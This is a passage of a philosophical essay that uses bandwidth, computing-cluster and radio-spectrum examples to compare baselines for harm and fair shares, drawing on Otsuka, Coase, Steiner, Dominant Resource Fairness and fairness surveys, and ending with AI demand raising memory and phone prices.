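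The same method can help choose a rule for sharing computers. Suppose a university cluster has three users. A has a short job due soon, B is waiting for a part that won't arrive for several days, and C has a job that takes all week. The table shows how many days late each job would be.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Short jobs may interrupt long ones | 0 | 5 | 2 |

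If a day's delay matters equally to everyone, A has a stronger objection to the first rule than C has to the second. A can object that it would be better off under another available rule. B is as late as A under the first rule but can't make this objection, because no available rule would help B.

In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, Otsuka (2017) argues that such complaints carry moral weight. In his main example, you are going to adopt twins, one of whom will be Beth. If you choose the first option, Beth will die at 50 and her twin will be Ann, who will live to 71. If you choose the second, Beth will live to 70 and her twin will be a different child, Cathy, who will die at 50. The children's lifespans total one year more under the first option, so someone who looks only at lifespans will prefer it. Otsuka prefers the second, because under the first Beth would miss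 twenty years she could have had. Under the second, Cathy could not have lived longer, and Ann will never exist to complain.

Otsuka doesn't think a complaint always wins. Suppose a third option would let Cathy live to 69, alongside another child who would die at 50. Cathy would then have almost as strong a complaint against the second option as Beth has against the first, and Otsuka returns to favoring the first. His point about added options also applies to the cluster, though his reasoning about Ann doesn't apply to people the university refuses access, since they exist and can object. If short jobs could interrupt long ones only at night, A and C might each be half a day late. C could then reject unlimited interruption, because the night rule would shorten C's delay by a day and a half and delay A by only half a day.

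Scanlon's approach therefore still depends on a comparison, but with other rules that people could adopt. An operator can try out a night rule, which is easier than finding out how A would have done if C had never existed. The approach may also place a heavy burden on some users, and Scanlon admits that weighing everyone's reasons in this way tends to produce very demanding principles. If a hospital's jobs were always more urgent than C's, C might lose every comparison and never finish its work. A principle for the cluster would have to account for C's total burden over the year, not just the burden of each interruption.

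John Rawls, another social contract philosopher, does use a starting point. In *Political Liberalism*, he says that fair terms should benefit everyone compared with "a suitable benchmark". Otsuka (2025) explains in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* that Rawls's preferred benchmark is equality rather than how each person would do without the others.

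## Fair shares and entitlements as the baseline

The absence baseline compares people with how they would do without each other, and this comparison works in both directions. On the shared link, A would have more bandwidth without C, but C would also have more without A, so we can't use this baseline alone to decide who is harming whom. An equal benchmark like Rawls's avoids this problem.

### Harm in both directions

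In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Coase (1960) discussed businesses whose activities damage their neighbours. In one example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor who works next door. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner. As Coase put it, "to avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A". He thought we should ask which loss is more serious, whereas most people would say that the confectioner harms the doctor and ask how to restrain the confectioner.

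The machinery disturbed the doctor, but the doctor did nothing to the machinery. If it matters who physically caused the damage, this is a fair objection to treating the harm as mutual. The objection doesn't apply to the link, because A's data and C's data wait in the same queue and delay each other in the same way.

Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. One steer destroys $1 of crops a year, two destroy $3 and three destroy $6. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, keeping a third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer would pay him up to $3 not to keep the third steer, so keeping it still costs him $3. Coase concluded that if bargaining costs nothing, the legal right affects who pays but not the size of the herd.

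How much the farmer will pay the rancher to keep only two steers depends on the baseline, which is the number he believes the rancher would otherwise keep. If he believes it is three, he will pay up to $3. If he believes it is four, he will pay up to $6, since he would otherwise face the $9 fence instead of $3 of damage. Coase admits that a rancher might therefore enlarge his herd before the bargaining starts. Likewise, C could open ten connections to charge A for closing nine of them.

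Coase also points out that people can't trade rights until somebody has settled who has them. His argument about the herd doesn't show who should have them, because the herd is the same size whoever holds the rights. One answer is to start from what each person is due, which on the simplest view is an equal share.

### Equal shares of what nobody made

Some philosophers agree with Nozick that people own themselves but think everybody has an equal claim to natural resources. Their condition on taking resources is more demanding than his, which requires only that others be no worse off. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources, so people who hold more than that owe compensation to people who hold less. Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), lets people take unowned resources only if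 they leave enough for everyone else to take an equally advantageous share. He measures advantage by people's opportunities for well-being, not by the market value of the shares.

Radio frequencies are a natural resource to which both rules could apply. Suppose a valley has 90 megahertz (MHz) of usable frequencies, with each megahertz worth $1 a month, and C takes 60 while A and B have 15 each. On Steiner's view, an equal share is worth $30 a month, so C may keep the frequencies but owes A and B $15 a month each. Now suppose A is deaf and needs video, which uses far more spectrum than voice, to talk to friends as easily as B and C do. Otsuka's rule might then entitle A to 50 MHz and the others to 20 each. Applying Otsuka's rule requires knowing a good deal about people's lives, while applying Steiner's requires only knowing the price of the frequencies.

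The size of an equal share depends on how many people there are. If a fourth person moves into the valley, an equal share falls from 30 MHz to 22.5 MHz, and the other three owe the newcomer something although none has done anything new. An egalitarian can accept this, because arriving late doesn't seem a good reason to get less. But it also means anyone who has a child reduces everyone else's share.

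Neither rule applies directly to a computing cluster, because people made the machines and somebody paid for them. The case for equal shares of a cluster needs another basis, such as equal fees or equal membership of the university that runs it.

### Dividing processors and memory together

An equal share is also harder to define when users need several resources in different proportions. One task may need a lot of memory and another a lot of processors. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes giving every user the same fraction of their dominant resource, which is the one their tasks need most of as a fraction of the total available.

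Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, work through an example with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Let A's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 GB, while C's each need 3 processors and 1 GB. One of A's tasks uses a ninth of the processors and two ninths of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. One of C's uses a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory, so C's is processors. If *a* and *c* are the numbers of tasks that A and C run, the rule makes both as large as possible subject to three conditions:

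- *a* + 3*c* ≤ 9, because there are 9 processors;
- 4*a* + *c* ≤ 18, because there are 18 GB of memory;
- 2*a*/9 = *c*/3, because the dominant shares must be equal.

The third condition means *c* is two thirds of *a*. Substituting this into the first condition gives 3*a* ≤ 9, so A runs three tasks and C runs two. Together they use all the processors and 14 GB of memory.

| Arrangement | A's tasks | C's tasks |
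|---|---|---|
| Each alone on the whole cluster | 4.5 | 3 |
| Equal split, with 4.5 processors and 9 GB each | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 |

The table assumes that users can run fractions of a task. A and C both do better than under an equal split, which would leave A with processors it couldn't use and C with spare memory. Each runs at two thirds of its solo pace, an absolute harm of one third. When users always want more and need their resources in fixed proportions, a user's dominant share equals the fraction of its solo pace that it keeps, so equal dominant shares mean equal absolute harm.

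Parkes and colleagues list other advantages. No user would prefer another's allocation. With C's 6 processors and 2 GB, A could run only half a task, and with A's 3 processors and 12 GB, C could run only one. Users also can't gain by lying about their needs. If A claimed that its tasks needed 2 processors each, it would get 4.5 processors and 9 GB, which is enough for only 2.25 of its real tasks.

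Parkes and colleagues say that guaranteeing that nobody does worse than under an equal split is appropriate when each user contributes equally to the system. If A and C each brought half the machines, an equal split would give each what they would have alone, so neither would lose by joining the pool. If A brought two thirds of the machines, half the cluster would be a poor benchmark for A, who would have more alone. Parkes and colleagues therefore extend the rule to weight users by their contributions.

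With *m* kinds of resource, the rule can produce as little as roughly 1/*m* of the best possible total output. But Parkes and colleagues prove that this can happen under any rule that does any one of three things: guarantee people at least the value of an equal split, prevent envy or make lying pointless. Users also often can't split a task. Someone whose task needs 2 processors and 1 GB gets nothing from half of each. With tasks like these, no rule can do all three of the following: make lying pointless, avoid waste and guarantee everyone the value of an equal split. Parkes and colleagues propose a method that allocates one task at a time. It avoids waste and guarantees the value of an equal split, but users may gain by lying.

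Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design document for software that schedules jobs on clusters, describes a simple way to apply the original rule. Whenever there is room, the scheduler starts a task from the job with the smallest dominant share. In the example above, it would start one of A's tasks, then one of C's, and keep alternating until A had three running and C had two.

### One operator, a thousand agents

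Kube-Batch calculates shares per job, not per person. Parkes and colleagues note that the claimants in such a system could be jobs, users, companies or programs acting for them. The choice matters a lot if one operator can run many agents. Suppose operator A runs one agent, operator C runs a thousand, and each agent could use the whole cluster. If every agent has an equal claim, A is entitled to less than 0.1 per cent of the cluster and has no complaint if it gets that much. If every operator has an equal claim, A is entitled to half, so C has taken nearly all of A's share.

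The rule stops C from gaining by lying about what a task needs, but not from gaining by registering more agents.

Counting operators can be just as unfair. If C runs its agents for a thousand customers, each customer gets a two-thousandth of the cluster while A gets half. One could instead count the people the agents serve, but somebody would have to check that C's customers exist and that A hasn't signed up twice. Weighting shares by payment avoids these checks, because C's total share stays the same however many agents it divides its payment among. However, this gives the largest shares to whoever can pay most.

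The reason for sharing equally is probably the best guide to what the operator should count. If the users have paid equal fees, the operator should count fees, and if they are equal members of a university, it should count members. Neither reason supports counting agents, since C can create any number of them.

### Prior use, contracts and quotas

Many systems give people particular entitlements rather than aiming for equality. A user who gets less than their entitlement can complain even if everyone else gets less than that user does.

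Prior use is one possible source of entitlements. A and B had 45 Mbps each before C joined the link, and they may have made plans that depend on it. But if prior use entitles them to keep 45 each, C can't send anything. Such a rule would also encourage people to use as much as possible before newcomers arrive. English law hasn't always protected the earlier user. In *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), the case behind Coase's example, the confectioner had run his machinery for decades before the doctor built a consulting room beside it, and the court still ordered him to stop.

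A contract is more definite, but it binds only the people who made it. Suppose A's provider has promised 20 Mbps and A gets 15 because C is sending a large file. The provider owes A the missing 5 Mbps. If C kept within its own contract, A's complaint is against the provider for selling more capacity than the link could carry.

Quotas inside an organization work similarly. Suppose a cluster reserves 50 processors each for A and C but lets either borrow the other's idle ones. C borrows 30 overnight, and in the morning A takes them back. C's job slows down, so C is worse off than it was a minute earlier and than it would be if A were absent. On the entitlement baseline, A has done no harm, because C had no right to those processors. That seems correct, but only if the quotas are reasonable. If the administrator had reserved 90 processors for a friend and 10 for A, the friend could use all 90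 without harming A by this standard.

### The terms people are used to

People also feel entitled to terms that nobody has promised them. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) surveyed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone about how firms set prices and wages. They found that people judge new terms against a *reference transaction*, usually the most recent terms between the same parties or the going rate. People thought customers were entitled to the reference price and the firm to its usual profit.

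| What the firm does | Share who call it unfair |
|---|---|
| Raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 82% |
| Charges 25% more for a scarce kind of apple that cost it no more than usual | 63% |
| Charges 30 cents more for lettuce that cost it 30 cents more | 21% |
| Cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others now work for $7 | 83% |
| Pays $7 an hour to a replacement after that employee leaves | 27% |
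| Raises a tenant's rent after learning that the tenant is unlikely to move | 91% |

If people judge computing in the same way, they would resent an operator who raised the price of processor time just before a deadline shared by many users, but they would mostly accept the same increase if the operator's electricity bill had gone up.

The reference price isn't always clear. When a car was in short supply, 71 per cent of respondents thought it unfair for a dealer to start charging $200 above the list price. Only 42 per cent objected when a dealer who had been selling the car for $200 below the list price withdrew the discount. Both dealers raised the price by $200, but some respondents apparently took the list price as the baseline in both cases.

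Kahneman and colleagues present their results as a description of what people think is fair, not a theory of what is fair. They say that the reference transaction serves as a baseline because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, and that terms people resent at first may later become the reference. Herz and Taubinsky found evidence of this in an experiment where buyers used to high prices were more likely to consider them fair. If C took 60 Mbps every day for a year, A might come to think of 15 Mbps as normal. An operator can therefore use such surveys to predict complaints, but they are weak evidence of what A is owed.

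### Going round in a circle

A more basic objection to the entitlement baseline is that it can be circular. On this baseline, C harms A if C leaves A with less than A is owed. We therefore can't explain why C owes A 30 Mbps by saying that leaving A with less would be harmful.

Defenders of Mill's harm principle may want to risk this by counting only wrongful losses as harm, because if every loss counts, the principle allows the state to interfere with almost anything. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) argues that neither welfare-based nor morality-based definitions of harm make the principle plausible. Petersen thinks that counting only wrongful harms makes the notion of harm redundant, and argues in *Harm and Criminalization* that the counterfactual baseline, despite its problems, is better than its rivals.

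The best reply is to settle what people are owed without mentioning harm. A court can determine who owns a bicycle from who made, bought or inherited it, and then treat stealing it as a harm to the owner. Similarly, A's claim to 20 Mbps may come from a contract, or from a rule of equal division that the users have accepted. Neither argument is circular, but we can no longer use harm to explain why A has the claim.

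We would still need the concept of harm to work out compensation. Suppose the provider promises A 20 Mbps and falls 5 Mbps short on two nights. On the first night, A is asleep. On the second, the shortfall ruins a lecture for which A had paid $10. The provider broke its promise to the same extent both times, but only the second breach left A worse off. To work out compensation, we have to compare how A did with how A would have done with the full 20 Mbps, and the list of entitlements doesn't contain that information. This is a good answer to the charge that harm is redundant in deciding compensation, but it doesn't help a university that is still deciding what quotas to set and wants to know which arrangement would harm people least.

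McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, limit what counts as harm without relying on what anyone is owed. On their account, a living thing is harmed only if its body is damaged or its surroundings impair its capacity to meet its needs. These needs are mostly ones it can't choose to give up. A hunger striker, for example, can refuse food but can't stop needing it. For people as citizens, they also include the capacities to judge what is just and to form a view of what makes life good. They hold that a statement about what somebody needs isn't a moral judgement, so defining harm by needs isn't circular.

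On this view, C could harm A by cutting off a connection that A relies on for medical care, but not by making A's film blurry. The university could use that distinction to set priorities. But the account is too narrow to cover every loss that matters on a cluster. A firm that loses half of its processors to an intruder may not lack anything that a living thing needs, yet it would be odd to deny that the intruder harmed it.

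### When AI companies make phones dearer

The choice of baseline makes a large difference when one buyer's demand raises the price for others. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that the market research firm IDC estimates supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for making memory chips, which phones also need. In its December 2026 forecast, IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and by another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682. It expects shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

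The rise in the average price exaggerates how much more a given phone costs. As GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out, the average can rise without any change in prices if cheap models make up less of the market. Suppose half of all phones cost $150 and half cost $650, for an average of $400. If the cheap ones fall to a quarter of sales, the average rises 31 per cent to $525, although every phone costs the same as before. But IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30 per cent. People who can no longer find a phone for $150 have also lost something, even if the others cost no more.

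On the absence baseline, AI companies have harmed these people, who would have had cheaper phones if the demand for AI had never arisen. What would happen if that demand stopped now is a separate question. Hunt (2026) reports in *Think PC prices are bad now?* that analysts don't expect PC sales to recover even if demand for AI falls, but a slow recovery wouldn't show that the demand had done no damage. The harm is also hard to attribute to any one company, because its competitors might well have bought the same memory chips if it hadn't.

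Many entitlement views imply that AI companies do not harm phone buyers by raising the price of memory. Phone buyers had no right to last year's prices, and the chip makers were free to sell to somebody else. Nozick similarly excludes losses from competition. Coase's point about reciprocity supports this conclusion, because phone buyers also raise the price of memory for AI companies. If outbidding someone is harmful, anyone who buys something scarce harms everyone else who wanted it.

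Another argument is that a higher price transfers money instead of destroying anything. Suppose a chip maker will sell a chip for $20 or more, a phone maker would pay up to $30 for it, and an AI company would pay up to $50. Without the AI company, the phone maker might buy the chip for $20 and gain $10. If the AI company bids, it gets the chip for about $30. The phone maker loses its $10 gain, but the chip maker gets $10 more and the AI company gains $20. The AI company also has to pay about what the chip was worth to the phone maker. By contrast, when C slows A's call on a link with no charge for extra traffic, C pays nothing for A's loss.

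But the AI company's payment goes to the chip maker, not to the family that can't afford a phone. The argument shows that the total gain is larger, but some of the people involved may still be harmed. Like the Clarke payment, it measures gains by what people can pay. McLeod and colleagues quote Rawls's remark that a competitive price system "gives no consideration to needs". If everyone had similar means, losing to a higher bid would be easier to accept as fair. When means are very unequal, the family has a complaint, but mainly about how society distributes money rather than about the AI company's bid.

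The survey evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Phone makers who pass on the cost of memory are like the grocer with the lettuce, whom most respondents excused. Chip makers who charge more because of a shortage are like the shop that raised the price of its shovels, although people seem to accept market prices for goods with an active resale market. In both cases, respondents judged the seller. Kahneman and colleagues didn't ask whether customers who bought shovels early had wronged those who came later, so we can't infer from their results whether people would blame the AI companies for buying the chips.

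The absence baseline is too strict as a rule about what buyers may do, since it would condemn phone buyers along with AI companies. Rejecting it doesn't excuse every purchase. A company that bought memory only to keep it from its rivals would break Gauthier's proviso, because it would gain only by making them worse off. And someone who can no longer afford the phone they need to get medical care may have a claim to help, whether or not anyone harmed them by raising its price.
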